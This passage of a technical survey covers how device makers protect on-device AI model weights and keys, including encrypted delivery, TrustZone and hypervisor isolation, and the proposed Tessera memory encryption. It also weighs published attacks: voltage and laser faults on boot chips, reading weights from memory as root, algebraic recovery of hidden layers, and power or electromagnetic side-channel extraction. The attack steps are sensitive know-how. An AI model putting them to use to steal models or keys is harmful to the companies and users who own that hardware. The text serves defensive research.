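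Other researchers avoided the detectors. Cullen's attack used a power supply that the detectors did not monitor. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock, but the USB bootloader runs on a slower one, so a voltage fault could pass undetected. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers can disturb one part of the chip without triggering detectors elsewhere on it.

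Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimates of how effective the detectors are, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably and how much a laser attack costs. Two chip revisions fixed four of the five published attacks, according to Muench and colleagues. The fifth, which reads the fuses with an ion beam, requires laboratory access (A4).

Detectors work better when combined with other defences. In 2025, researchers attacked a Mercedes-Benz immobiliser, the unit that stops a car from starting without its key. It had voltage and clock monitors, sealed fuses and active memory protection, and the researchers only partly broke it. The summary of their TROOPERS conference talk, *Happy Little Accidents*, calls the device "Best-in-Class".

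Manufacturers that use an unprotected chip can still make the circuit board harder to tamper with. NVIDIA suggested covering the sensitive parts of X2 boards with tough resin or metal shields and building capacitors into the board itself. Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker targeting only one device could move the chip to a board of their own.

### Keys that software never sees

A chip can also limit what an attacker gains after a successful fault. The Tesla chip's most important keys go straight from one-time memory into a key slot in the encryption hardware. Code on the security processor can use a key in the slot to encrypt data or derive another key, but it cannot read the original.

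Kühnapfel and colleagues list the results for HW4:

| Key | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Extractable |
| Weight encryption key | Protects the neural networks that Tesla sends to the car | Extractable |
| Flash protection key | Encrypts the main storage | Marked with a question mark |
| Chip's root key | Basis for other keys | Seems to be safe |
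| Chip's AES and HMAC keys | Encrypt data and derive other keys | Seem to be safe |

The board key and the weight encryption key were vulnerable because both pass through ordinary memory on the chip, where an attacker's code can read them once it has taken control. The researchers advise using key slots wherever possible. An attacker can still use a key in a slot on the compromised computer, but cannot copy it for use elsewhere.

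TROPIC01 applies the same idea to a stored secret. It releases the secret only for the correct input, limits the number of tries in hardware and keeps the keys involved out of the processor's reach. Ledger Donjon had full control of the chip's firmware but could not get the secret in a month of trying. Tropic Square, the chip's maker, then found a way past the barrier, and once the Ledger researchers knew that one existed, they found flaws that did the same. Both routes require altered firmware, so an attacker still needs the laser faults or some equivalent. The separation gave Tropic Square time to disclose the problem and start work on new silicon.

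### When attempts are unlimited

An attacker who owns the device can restart it all day, so even a fault with a low success rate can eventually work. The speed of each attempt matters as much as its chance of success. Bittner and colleagues note that a fault that works 1% of the time at hundreds of attempts per second is more useful than one that works 10% of the time at three per second. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the attacker had to wait a minute between attempts.

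| Target | Success per attempt | Attempts per second | Mean time | Mean time at one attempt per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla HW4 | 0.49% | 33 | 6 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| MediaTek Dimensity 7300 | 0.1% to 1% | About 1 | 2 to 17 minutes | 2 to 17 hours |
| RP2350, highest detector setting | 0.00016% | 30 | Just under 6 hours | 14 months |

Waiting alone would not save the HW4, but together with good detectors it could make an attack impractical.

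Enforcing the wait is difficult because the chip would have to keep a record of failed starts even without power, and an attacker who controls the power could cut it before the chip records a failure. To prevent this, the chip could record each attempt before starting its checks, but that would wear out its memory or use up fuses. The chip would also have to allow for accidental failures, such as when a car battery's voltage drops on a cold morning. A fixed delay at every start is simpler, but few drivers would accept waiting a minute for their car's computer.

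Some chip makers do not try to stop this attacker. MediaTek told Ledger that electromagnetic faults are out of scope for the Dimensity 7300 because it is a consumer chip, not one for finance or hardware security modules. Ledger, whose wallets rely on secure elements, thinks phones should use them too. MediaTek's position is reasonable for a cheap camera that holds nothing valuable. But if the same chip guards an expensive model or a key shared by a whole fleet, the device maker has to add the missing protection or keep those secrets off the device.

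## Keeping model weights secret in storage and memory

Encryption can protect model weights most of the time, but an accelerator normally computes on unencrypted weights, so a readable copy has to exist somewhere on the device. Some cryptographic methods compute directly on encrypted data, but Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *TZ-LLM* that these methods slow inference significantly, especially on phones. In practice, designers try to keep the readable copy small and short-lived, and to put it where an attacker cannot reach it.

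### Where the weights are readable

Suppose a camera maker encrypts its model for download and keeps it encrypted in flash, but does nothing more. The weights then pass through these stages:

| Stage | Form | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Encrypted | Only someone with the key |
| Flash storage | Encrypted | Only someone with the key |
| Memory of the program that loads the model | Readable | That program and anyone with root access |
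| DRAM buffer for the accelerator | Readable | The accelerator, the kernel and anyone who probes the memory bus |
| On-chip memory of the accelerator | Readable | The accelerator, and the next job if nothing clears the memory |
| Crash reports and discarded buffers | Readable | Whoever receives the report or is given the memory next |

Disk encryption alone protects less than this, because the model is an ordinary readable file once Linux has unlocked the disk. The Jetson start-up flaw described above also gave an attacker the disk key.

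Many products do not protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most mobile apps left their models unencrypted. The others encrypted only the model file, so an attacker could still copy the weights from memory.

### How Tesla delivers weights to its cars

Tesla's HW4 Autopilot computer also protects several of the later stages. Kühnapfel and colleagues worked out how it handles the neural networks that Tesla sends to its cars. It uses two small processors on the main chip: a safety processor and a security processor that contains the encryption hardware.

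1. The Autopilot computer downloads the weights, which Tesla has encrypted with a weight encryption key.
2. The computer requests that key separately. Tesla's server creates a one-time key pair and combines the private half with the computer's public key, which produces a shared secret. The server uses the secret to encrypt ("wrap") the weight key, adds an authentication tag and signs the package.
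3. The safety processor checks the signature with a Tesla public key stored in its firmware. With help from the security processor, it combines the computer's private key with the server's one-time public key. This produces the same shared secret, which unwraps the weight key.
4. The weight key is now readable in the safety processor's memory. The two processors encrypt it again, this time with an AES key that belongs to the chip, and save the result in flash with a MAC.
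5. When the NPU needs the model, the computer loads the encrypted weights into secure memory. The processors unwrap the weight key with the chip key and decrypt the weights there. The readable weights never leave the NPU's secure memory.

Wrapping the key separately would let Tesla encrypt a large file once and prepare only a short package for each car. Encrypting the weight key again under the chip key should let the car restart without contacting Tesla. It also makes a copy of the flash useless in another car if each chip has its own key.

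The scheme's weak point is the readable weight key in step 4, which the voltage glitch described above exposed. An attacker who has that key can decrypt the downloaded file on any computer, without breaking into the NPU's memory.

Moving the weight key into a hardware key slot would protect the weights only if the hardware also restricted where it writes decrypted weights. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the processor could have the weights decrypted into ordinary memory without seeing the key.

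### When devices share an encryption secret

A key shared by every device gives none of the protection that Tesla gets from a chip key. NVIDIA disclosed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-24148, on 31 March 2026. According to NVD, the start-up software of Jetson Xavier and Orin modules could set up a resource with an insecure default. An attacker could then read encrypted data, tamper with data or partly disable service "across devices sharing the same machine ID".

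A machine ID is a number that identifies one installation of Linux. It is normally random, but a factory that prepares one disk image and copies it to a thousand cameras can copy the ID as well. NVIDIA's description does not explain how the ID affects encryption. One plausible explanation is that the software derived a key like this:

key = KDF(secret, machine ID)

A key derivation function (KDF) always produces the same key from the same inputs. If all thousand cameras use the default secret and have the same machine ID, they also have the same key, and an attacker who extracts the key from one camera can decrypt the weights on all of them.

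NIST rated the flaw as exploitable over a network, without an account or any action by a user. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, records that the US agency CISA knew of no exploitation as of 1 April, the day after publication. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in versions 35.6.4 and 36.5 of the Jetson software. If the default did determine the encryption keys, a device would also have to re-encrypt its existing data after the update.

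To avoid the problem, a manufacturer can burn a different random secret into each chip's fuses and derive the storage keys from it. It then has to wrap the model key separately for each device, as Tesla does.

### Reading weights out of unified memory

With unified memory, the accelerator's copy of the weights is stored in memory that the main processor can also address. The kernel, not the IOMMU, controls the main processor's access to that memory, so anyone who controls the kernel can read the weights while the model is loaded.

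In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) copied the weights of three small models from memory on a Jetson AGX Xavier. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classify images, and DistilBERT-Tiny processes text. A program with root privileges used NVIDIA's memory driver to locate the weights in DRAM, then read them through /dev/mem, a special Linux file that gives access to physical memory. The copies matched the originals byte for byte.

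The attack that Naskar calls exploit-free requires root access, which the owner of a development board normally has. On a finished camera with secure boot and a locked-down Linux system, an attacker would first need a flaw, such as one of the driver bugs described earlier, to gain that access.

The attack also works only if the kernel allows access through /dev/mem to the memory that holds the weights. Many Linux kernels use a setting called STRICT_DEVMEM, which limits /dev/mem mostly to hardware registers and blocks ordinary DRAM. A kernel in lockdown mode closes /dev/mem completely. Naskar does not report the board's settings, but neither restriction can have covered the addresses that held the weights.

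These restrictions would not make the weights safe from root, though. Thistle's *Linux memory protection* notes that a privileged program can also read another program's memory through Linux's debugging functions. Thistle, which sells security software for devices, decrypts the model inside TrustZone and puts the result in a buffer. A kernel module guards the buffer by checking the signature of any program that tries to use it. This should stop an attacker who has root access but cannot change the kernel. An attacker who has taken over the kernel can get around the module, because it is part of the kernel.

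Naskar's experiment is therefore good evidence that unified memory does not hide weights from a privileged attacker, but not that every Jetson product is vulnerable to this method.

### Decrypting weights on the way to the accelerator

Naskar proposes Tessera, a design in which the DRAM holds only encrypted weights. A small circuit between the DRAM and the NPU decrypts each piece of the weights as the NPU fetches it. The decrypted weights go straight into the NPU's on-chip memory, which the main processor cannot access. If the operating system switches to another job, hardware clears that memory and the key before the next job starts.

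Tessera keeps model weights encrypted in DRAM on larger chips, similar to what the STM32N6 already does with weights in external flash. Each device has a private key in its fuses. The developer encrypts the model with a random AES key, then wraps that key for one device and one application. A secure processor unwraps the AES key and passes it directly to the decryption circuit.

The circuit uses AES in counter mode. Instead of encrypting the weights directly, it encrypts a number called a counter, which produces a string of random-looking bits called a keystream. It then combines the keystream with the data by XOR (⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. With *K* as the keystream, *M* as the readable data and *C* as the encrypted data:

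*C* = *M* ⊕ *K*, and *M* = *C* ⊕ *K*

The same counter must never encrypt two different pieces of data under the same key. If it does, the keystream cancels out:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = (*M*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*M*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂

An attacker who has only the encrypted data can compute this. The leak is worse for neural networks because many contain long runs of zeros. If *M*₂ is all zeros, the result is *M*₁, the other piece of the model, unencrypted.

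Tessera therefore builds the counter from the data's address. The circuit works on 64-byte lines, the amount that a processor normally fetches from DRAM at once. For a line at physical address *P*, the counter is:

CTR(*P*) = *N* ∥ ⌊*P* / 64⌋

Here *N* is a 96-bit number chosen for the model (a nonce), ∥ joins two strings of bits, and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The line number takes up the other 32 bits, so each line has a different counter in memory of up to 256 GiB.

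#### Gaps in the counter scheme

One AES operation produces only 16 bytes of keystream, so a 64-byte line needs four operations with four different inputs. Naskar's formula supplies only one input, and it already fills all 128 bits that AES accepts. Reusing the same 16 bytes across a line would leak the XOR of its four parts, which the design is meant to prevent.

Adding one to the counter for each further part, as counter mode usually does, would not work either, because neighbouring lines would share most of their keystream. For example, line 100 would use counters 100 to 103, and line 101 would use 101 to 104. Naskar's estimate of the circuit's size allows for one AES operation per 16 bytes, so Naskar probably intended the right design but gave an incomplete formula. Dividing the address by 16 instead of 64 would fix the formula, but the counter would then cover only 64 GiB.

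Updating a model can leak its weights if the new version reuses the old key, nonce and addresses. An attacker who saved the old encrypted file can XOR it with the new one, and unchanged weights appear as zeros. If the attacker also has the old weights in readable form, they can calculate all the new ones. A new key prevents this even if the nonce and addresses stay the same, because it produces an unrelated keystream. Naskar specifies a random key for each model, but this doesn't help if a developer treats an update as the same model and keeps the key and nonce.

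Using physical addresses also causes a problem because the developer encrypts the model before it reaches the device and cannot know where in DRAM the operating system will put it. Either every device must load the model at a fixed address, or something trusted must re-encrypt it at each load. With re-encryption, shifting the model slightly in memory between loads puts different weights at the same address under the same key and nonce, which leaks their XOR. Counting from the start of the model file instead of physical address zero would avoid this, as long as every release had a new key or nonce.

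Counter mode also does not detect changes to the encrypted weights. Naskar considers this the most important gap to close before production.

#### What the performance figures mean

Naskar compares Tessera with encryption that works on whole 4,096-byte pages of memory. If the NPU needs only *t* bytes from a page, such a system has to fetch and decrypt this many times as much data:

⌈4096 / *t*⌉ (rounded up)

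The result is 4096 / 128 = 32 times for a 128-byte group of parameters and 15 times for a 288-byte group. Tessera would fetch two lines for the 128-byte group, with no waste. For the 288-byte group, it would fetch at least five lines, or 320 bytes, which is 11% more than necessary.

The 32-fold penalty applies only to the smallest fetches. Naskar estimates a fivefold penalty over the whole of ResNet-18. The comparison is also unfair to AMD's and Intel's memory encryption, which Naskar gives as examples of the page-based method. These systems can encrypt selected pages, but they decrypt data in small blocks as the memory controller reads it. Their weakness here is that they also decrypt data for the main processor, so a program with root access can still read the weights.

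Tessera should reduce throughput only slightly because the circuit can calculate the keystream while the DRAM is still fetching the data. On a Jetson AGX Orin, Naskar measured 12.1 nanoseconds for the AES calculation, run in software on the main processor, and 38.7 nanoseconds for a DRAM access. Only the XOR would add delay, at two extra clock cycles for every 128, so the model predicts 98.5% of normal throughput.

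No one has built a Tessera chip, and the model leaves out details of how DRAM schedules requests. It also assumes a memory bandwidth of 22.4 GB/s. The Orin's memory can reach about 205 GB/s, so a circuit that kept up with it would need about nine times the AES capacity. Naskar estimates that the smaller circuit would take up 0.04 mm², so the larger one would still be a tiny part of the chip.

### Fitting a model into TrustZone

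Tessera needs new chips, but most Arm chips in phones and cameras already have TrustZone. TrustZone divides the chip into a normal world, where Linux runs, and a secure world for trusted programs. A hardware filter blocks the normal world from a few regions of DRAM, typically up to eight, each of which must be contiguous.

The secure world was designed for small jobs such as managing keys, and it typically has only 10 to 32 MB of memory (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *ASGARD*). The three-billion-parameter model from the smart camera example takes up 1.5 GB, nearly 50 times the top of that range. Manufacturers also usually leave the NPU in the normal world, where all applications can use it.

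A small model can run entirely in the secure world on the main processor. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues did this in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), using a Jetson AGX Orin with OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world. Their tools convert a model into WebAssembly, a portable program format, and encrypt it with a key derived from a secret in the chip's fuses. A trusted program then decrypts and runs the model without a network connection.

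This added 6% to the inference time of an unmodified model, and the overhead was 22% compared with a program rewritten by hand for OP-TEE. Developers don't have to rewrite each model, but the conversion tool supports only about half of the operations in ONNX, the model format it reads, and OP-TEE limits each program to a single thread.

Leaving out the accelerator slows the model far more than that. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a language model with eight billion parameters processed a 128-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one) in 1.9 seconds on the NPU and 30 seconds on the main processor. *TEE-X* (2026) accepts a similar slowdown for vision models because using the graphics processor could expose the weights. It recovers some speed with instructions that do four multiplications at once.

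### Is it enough to hide a few layers?

Another way to work within the small secure memory is to put only part of the model there. DarkneTZ, a 2020 system, ran a network's first layers in the normal world and its last layers in TrustZone to hinder membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Hiding the last layers, which leak the most about this, reduced the risk.

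That is a narrower aim than keeping the model secret. All the layers outside TrustZone are readable, and they can help an attacker recover the rest. Suppose that only the final layer is hidden. It usually computes:

*z* = *Vh* + *c*

The attacker can see *h*, because the exposed layers produce it, and *z*, if the device reports its full scores. The unknowns are the weights *V* and *c*. If *h* has *d* entries, *d* + 1 suitable inputs are enough to solve for *V* and *c* with basic algebra. In ResNet-18, *h* has 512 entries and the final layer has 513,000 parameters, so 513 suitable pictures could reveal every parameter in that layer. A camera that processes 30 pictures a second would process them in about 17 seconds.

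The calculation fails if the device reports only a label or hides several layers, because the relationship is no longer linear. The attacker can still train replacements for the hidden layers, starting from the exposed ones, which is easier than training a whole model.

Public models make this easier still. Many private models are public models that a company has trained further on its own data. According to Oesch and colleagues, work on TEESlice, a later system, showed that an attacker can use the public original to defeat earlier ways of dividing a model. They conclude that designers should choose the hidden part by what is secret and what the attacker already knows, not by which layers can be protected with the least overhead.

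TEESlice separates a model's public and private parts before training, so the exposed part contains nothing private. Wang and colleagues object that this requires changing the model and still leaves some parameters outside the TEE. The developer also has to plan for this separation from the start.

Other systems send all the heavy layers to the accelerator but disguise their weights first. The TEE has to disguise and restore data at every step. Moon and colleagues simulated one such system, ShadowNet, and found that it took more than four times as long as their own method. According to Wang and colleagues, attacks based on public models can also undo this kind of disguise.

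Hiding a few layers can therefore limit what a model reveals about its training data, or protect a private addition to a public model. But it does not keep an ordinary model secret from someone who can read the remaining layers and query the device.

### Bringing the accelerator into the secure world

Wang and colleagues run a whole language model in TrustZone and let it use the NPU. A full NPU driver would add about 60,000 lines of code to the secure world, and each line could contain a bug. Their system, TZ-LLM, therefore leaves scheduling and power management to the ordinary driver in Linux. A secure driver of about 1,000 lines takes over only to run a protected job:

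1. The secure driver blocks Linux from the NPU's control registers.
2. It waits for any ordinary job to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the secure memory and starts the protected job.
4. When the job ends, it withdraws this access and returns the NPU to Linux.

Ordinary jobs must stop running before the NPU gets access to secure memory, because a malicious job that was still running could copy the weights out.

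Weights are harder to keep secret in memory than in storage. A model with eight billion parameters needs about 8 GB at eight bits per weight, half the DRAM on Wu and colleagues' test board. Permanently reserving that much memory slows other programs. In their test, a database handled 43% fewer transactions per second when memory was reserved this way.

Giving the memory back after each use causes delays, because TrustZone needs one contiguous block and Linux has to move other programs' data to free one. Wu and colleagues measured 6.4 seconds to obtain 8 GB this way, compared with 0.6 seconds for ordinary memory. In Wang and colleagues' tests, moving data, loading the file, decrypting it and starting the software together delayed the first token by 11.6 seconds.

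TZ-LLM hides much of the delay by loading and decrypting later layers while the NPU computes with earlier ones, which is possible because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. Compared with an unprotected model that also loads from flash, the first token arrived 5% to 28% later on average, depending on the model and task, and later tokens came 1% to 5% more slowly. An unprotected model that stays in memory is up to 8.5 times faster with short prompts.

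### Isolation with a hypervisor

A hypervisor can protect memory in 4 KB pages instead of a few large blocks. It keeps its own translation tables below those of the operating system. When the hypervisor removes a page from its tables, Linux can no longer reach that page, even if an attacker controls the kernel. The pages don't have to be adjacent, so the system doesn't need to clear a continuous block.

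Moon and colleagues used this method in a system called ASGARD, which runs the model in a separate virtual machine with direct access to the NPU. The virtual machine can use the manufacturer's NPU software unchanged. The hypervisor controls the NPU's IOMMU and resets the NPU before another program uses it. A hypervisor that didn't control the IOMMU could leave the kind of gap that the graphics processor attack on Samsung phones exploited.

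The protection added about 2% to the inference time of MobileNetV1, a small image model. Models that often hand work back from the NPU to the main processor had more overhead, up to 34% in the worst case. Rearranging the work to reduce these interruptions cut that to 3%.

The extra translation tables can slow other programs too. Wang and colleagues measured an average performance loss of 2% and a maximum of almost 10%. They chose TrustZone's large blocks partly because those cause delays only while a model loads. Wu and colleagues instead switch off the extra translation whenever no protected model is active. In their tests, other programs kept 97% of their normal speed.

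| Method | Tested by | Memory | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone, main processor only | Wu and colleagues | About 8 GB for eight billion parameters | 30 seconds of computing before the first token, against 1.9 on an NPU |
| TrustZone with NPU | Wang and colleagues | About 8 GB, returned when Linux needs it | First token 5% to 28% later, then 1% to 5% slower |
| TrustZone with page-by-page protection and NPU | Wu and colleagues | About 8 GB, returned page by page | First token 10 times sooner than in a basic TrustZone design |
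| Virtual machine with NPU | Moon and colleagues | 512 MB in the tests | About 2% slower on MobileNetV1 |
| Tessera | Naskar | No reserved DRAM | 1.5% less throughput, modelled only |

The models and baselines differ, so the rows cannot be ranked against each other. The first four rows also come from boards with closely related Rockchip processors, and other chips may behave differently.

None of the four systems tested on real boards protects against someone who probes the memory bus. TrustZone blocks software from secure memory but does not encrypt it, so the weights cross the circuit board in readable form. Moon and colleagues expect Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture, which encrypts protected memory, to protect against this attack. Without such encryption, these systems are better suited to protecting weights from malware than from a well-equipped device owner.

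Researchers have given model theft more attention than most other threats to edge AI. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and finds that half of the proposed defences concerned model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. Few of these defences have reached products. Moon and colleagues blame TrustZone's small memory, its lack of access to accelerators and its incompatibility with manufacturers' existing software.

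### A secure weight module

A more ambitious proposal is to keep the weights in a separate piece of tamper-resistant hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society on which security work mattered most. A "tamper-proof secure weight module" ranked eighth in importance, while running models in hardware-protected environments, as the systems above do, ranked fourth. The survey was mainly about the most advanced AI systems, which run in data centres, but the module would also suit a device that an attacker can take home.

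The module is still a proposal, so no one has measured its overhead. It would have to move far more data than a secure element, because a language model normally reads all its weights for every token. For a model with 1.5 GB of weights generating ten tokens a second, the module would have to supply 15 GB per second.

The module would also need a safe way to deliver the weights. If it sent them unencrypted to an ordinary accelerator, an attacker could record them on the connection between the two. The designers could encrypt the connection and put a decryption circuit like Tessera's inside the accelerator. Or they could build the accelerator into the module, so that only inputs and results crossed its boundary. With this second design, the manufacturer would have to fix the amount of protected memory when building the device, which would limit the size of any model installed later.

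## Recovering models from power use and radio emissions

Encryption and isolated memory can stop software from reading the weights, but the accelerator still has to multiply with them, and that arithmetic produces a measurable signal. An attacker who has captured a device (A3) can record the signal with a probe above the chip and use it to recover the model without reading any memory.

An attacker may recover a model's architecture or its exact weights, or produce a working imitation. The architecture is the list of layers with their types and sizes, which reveals the design but none of the results of training. The exact weights give the attacker a complete copy. An imitation has somewhat different weights but gives nearly the same answers, which is enough for most attackers.

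### From bit flips to a weight

A chip keeps the numbers it is working on in registers. Changing a bit in a register moves a little electric charge, so the chip draws more current when more bits change. The changing current also creates a magnetic field, which a small coil can detect. Power and electromagnetic recordings therefore carry similar information, but a coil can isolate the signal from one part of the chip.

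An accelerator cannot add up all the products in a layer at once. It builds the total step by step:

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

An attacker who knows the inputs *x* and has already recovered the earlier weights can calculate the previous sum *s*ⱼ₋₁. Only *w*ⱼ is unknown, and a 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values. Guessing all nine weights of a small image filter at once would mean searching 2¹⁴⁴ combinations.

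The method is called correlation power analysis:

1. Run the model on many known inputs and record the emission each time.
2. For each candidate weight, calculate the new sum and count the register bits that would change.
3. Calculate the correlation between these counts and the recordings.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest correlation, and use it to calculate the next sum.

Suppose the register starts at zero, so the number of changed bits is the number of ones in *w* × *x*. The true weight is 5, and the attacker is considering 3, 5 and 7. The recorded values are made up for the example.

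| Input | Recorded emission | Prediction for *w* = 3 | Prediction for *w* = 5 | Prediction for *w* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.26 | **0.97** | 0.67 |

For an input of 3, a candidate weight of 5 gives a product of 15, which is 1111 in binary, so the attacker predicts four changed bits. A weight of 10 would match equally well, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits. The next addition usually breaks the tie, so an attacker can recover the first two weights of a filter together.

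Four recordings are enough here only because the example has almost no noise. A real accelerator does many other calculations at the same time, which adds noise and weakens the correlation. The number of recordings needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so if the right weight correlates at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many.

### Reading the layers of Google's Edge TPU

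Google has not published the internal design of the Edge TPU, its accelerator for small devices. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) nevertheless recovered the architecture of models running on it. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board, scanned the chip in a ten-by-ten grid and placed the probe where the signal at the chip's apparent clock frequency was strongest.

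Each kind of layer leaves a recognisable pattern in the recording. To identify a layer, the researchers made a reference recording of each of 5,530 possible configurations on the same board and looked for the best match, then moved on to the next layer. Each reference needed only one recording, but the process took about three hours per layer. A 28-layer model would take three and a half days, and the largest one they tested, with 242 layers, about a month.

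Across 18 vision models, the researchers recovered an average of 99.91% of the settings correctly. The errors were small, such as reading a layer with 965 outputs as having 963. However, the recordings often did not show which earlier layers fed into a layer that combines two inputs, and the researchers assumed that an attacker would guess this correctly. The attacker also has to run other models on the same set-up. If secure boot prevents that on the stolen device, the attacker needs another board with the same chip, and its emissions may differ slightly.

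AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed* reports on a 2026 study that recovered some model architectures at long range from the emissions of graphics processors. Many companies build on public architectures, so this information is often not secret, but an attacker needs it before trying to recover the weights.

### Recovering weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards

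In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from the graphics processors of two Jetson boards. They removed the heat sinks and practised on identical hardware, changing one weight at a time to find where and when it affected the signal. On the Jetson Nano, a convenient spot for the probe was between two capacitors.

On the newer Orin Nano, one instruction multiplies four 8-bit weights by four inputs and adds the results, so an attacker would have to guess 32 bits at once. The researchers avoided this by setting three of the four inputs to zero. This is straightforward in the first layer, where the attacker supplies the inputs, but much harder in later layers.

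In a follow-up paper, *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores, the Orin's dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication. These multiply the same weight by several inputs at once, so the researchers added up the predicted bit changes for all the multiplications instead of treating all but one as noise. By also combining three moments from each recording, they recovered one weight with just over 10,000 recordings.

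| | Jetson Nano, BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, Kraken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit integers | 8-bit integers |
| Recordings | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, at most 3 million | About 100,000 on average |
| Time to record and align | 11 to 12 days | 2 days | Not reported |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | Not reported |
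| Recovered | 9,564 parameters in two layers | 316 parameters in one layer | All 288 weights in one layer |

An attacker can reuse one set of recordings for many weights but has to repeat the calculation for each. At six minutes per weight, a million weights would take one graphics processor more than 11 years, though the work divides easily among many processors. BarraCUDA describes a full extraction as possible for a well-funded company or state but does not attempt one.

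Parallel hardware makes models harder to recover. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reports that an earlier attack on a highly parallel accelerator worked only for filters with a single input and output channel.

A finished product would also be harder to attack than a development board. In BarraCUDA, the attacker knew the architecture and the network's exact inputs. An attacker who can only show pictures to a camera does not know the exact pixel values, because the sensor adds noise and the camera adjusts the image. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but a manufacturer cannot do that once an attacker has bought the device.

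### Exact weights and working imitations

Both Jetson studies stopped after one or two layers. To test deeper layers, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026) simulated an ideal attacker who sees the exact number of changed bits, without noise. This attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover an AES encryption key. For an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, even 150,000 recordings did not reveal every weight.

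One reason is rounding. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. Adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 therefore gives 8, so two weights that produce these products leave the same trace. Another reason is that a classifier gradually discards the differences between its inputs, so the numbers in later layers vary less, and correlation depends on that variation.

Rounding also helps an attacker who only wants an approximate copy, because it removes many of the small errors that wrong weights cause. In a simulated attack, 5,000 noise-free recordings were enough to build a copy of the eight-layer classifier that was about as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network needed 20,000 recordings. For ResNet-18, which the study counted as having 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough, and the computation alone cost over $5,000. The number of recordings needed grew exponentially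 with depth, while the total number of weights made little difference.

Qaiss and colleagues simulated 12.24 million recordings of a trained network, with realistic noise matched to BarraCUDA's results. They recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, but less than 2% of the second layer's. BarraCUDA had used random weights instead of trained ones, and it had supplied the true earlier weights when guessing each new one, so mistakes could not accumulate. BarraCUDA is good evidence that the weights leak, but not that anyone can copy a whole trained model this way.

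A partly recovered model can still be useful to an attacker. The attacker can usually tell where recovery starts to fail, because the best candidate no longer stands out from the others. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers recovered up to that point and trained the rest on their own data, which took fewer labelled images than training from scratch.

The comparison with AES also suggests that a thief would do better to target the 16- or 32-byte key that decrypts the weights. An unprotected decryption circuit may therefore be a much greater risk than the multiplications, and a manufacturer with a limited budget should protect that circuit first.

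### Language models

These attacks look impractical for now against a model with billions of weights. At five minutes per weight, one graphics processor would need about 28,500 years to recover the camera's three-billion-parameter model. A language model also converts each word into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker can't simply set three out of four inputs to zero.

Kraken reports a first attempt to recover weights from Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, running on a desktop graphics card. The antenna was a metre away, behind glass. The test assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and had to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. Kraken describes the attack as not yet practical.

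If a company adapted a public language model with LoRA, though, an attacker who has the public model needs to recover only the adaptation, which may be much smaller than the whole model. LoRA leaves each large matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, two thin matrices of width 16 contain 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million.

Recovering what a model is processing is easier than recovering its weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) placed a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 running the same Llama model. They trained a classifier on labelled recordings, and it identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had generated. Another version of the attack estimated the model's internal state and used the public weights to rank the model's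 vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For words absent from the training recordings, the right token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases.

These tests used short, fixed replies, a fixed processor speed and a signal from the device that marked when to record. A real attacker would have to find that moment without the signal. Images can leak too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images that an Edge TPU had processed.

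### Masking

Masking splits each sensitive number into random parts. To process the value 7, for example, the chip might choose 52 at random and use the parts 52 and −45. It multiplies each part by the weight separately and adds the results at the end:

*w* × 7 = *w* × 52 + *w* × (−45)

The chip picks new parts every time, so an attacker who does not know them cannot predict the emission from either multiplication, even with the correct weight.

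Activation functions are harder to protect. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, but the sign of a split number can't be determined from either part alone, so the chip needs special circuits that compute the result without joining the parts. Oesch and colleagues point out that the protection also has to cover transfers to and from memory.

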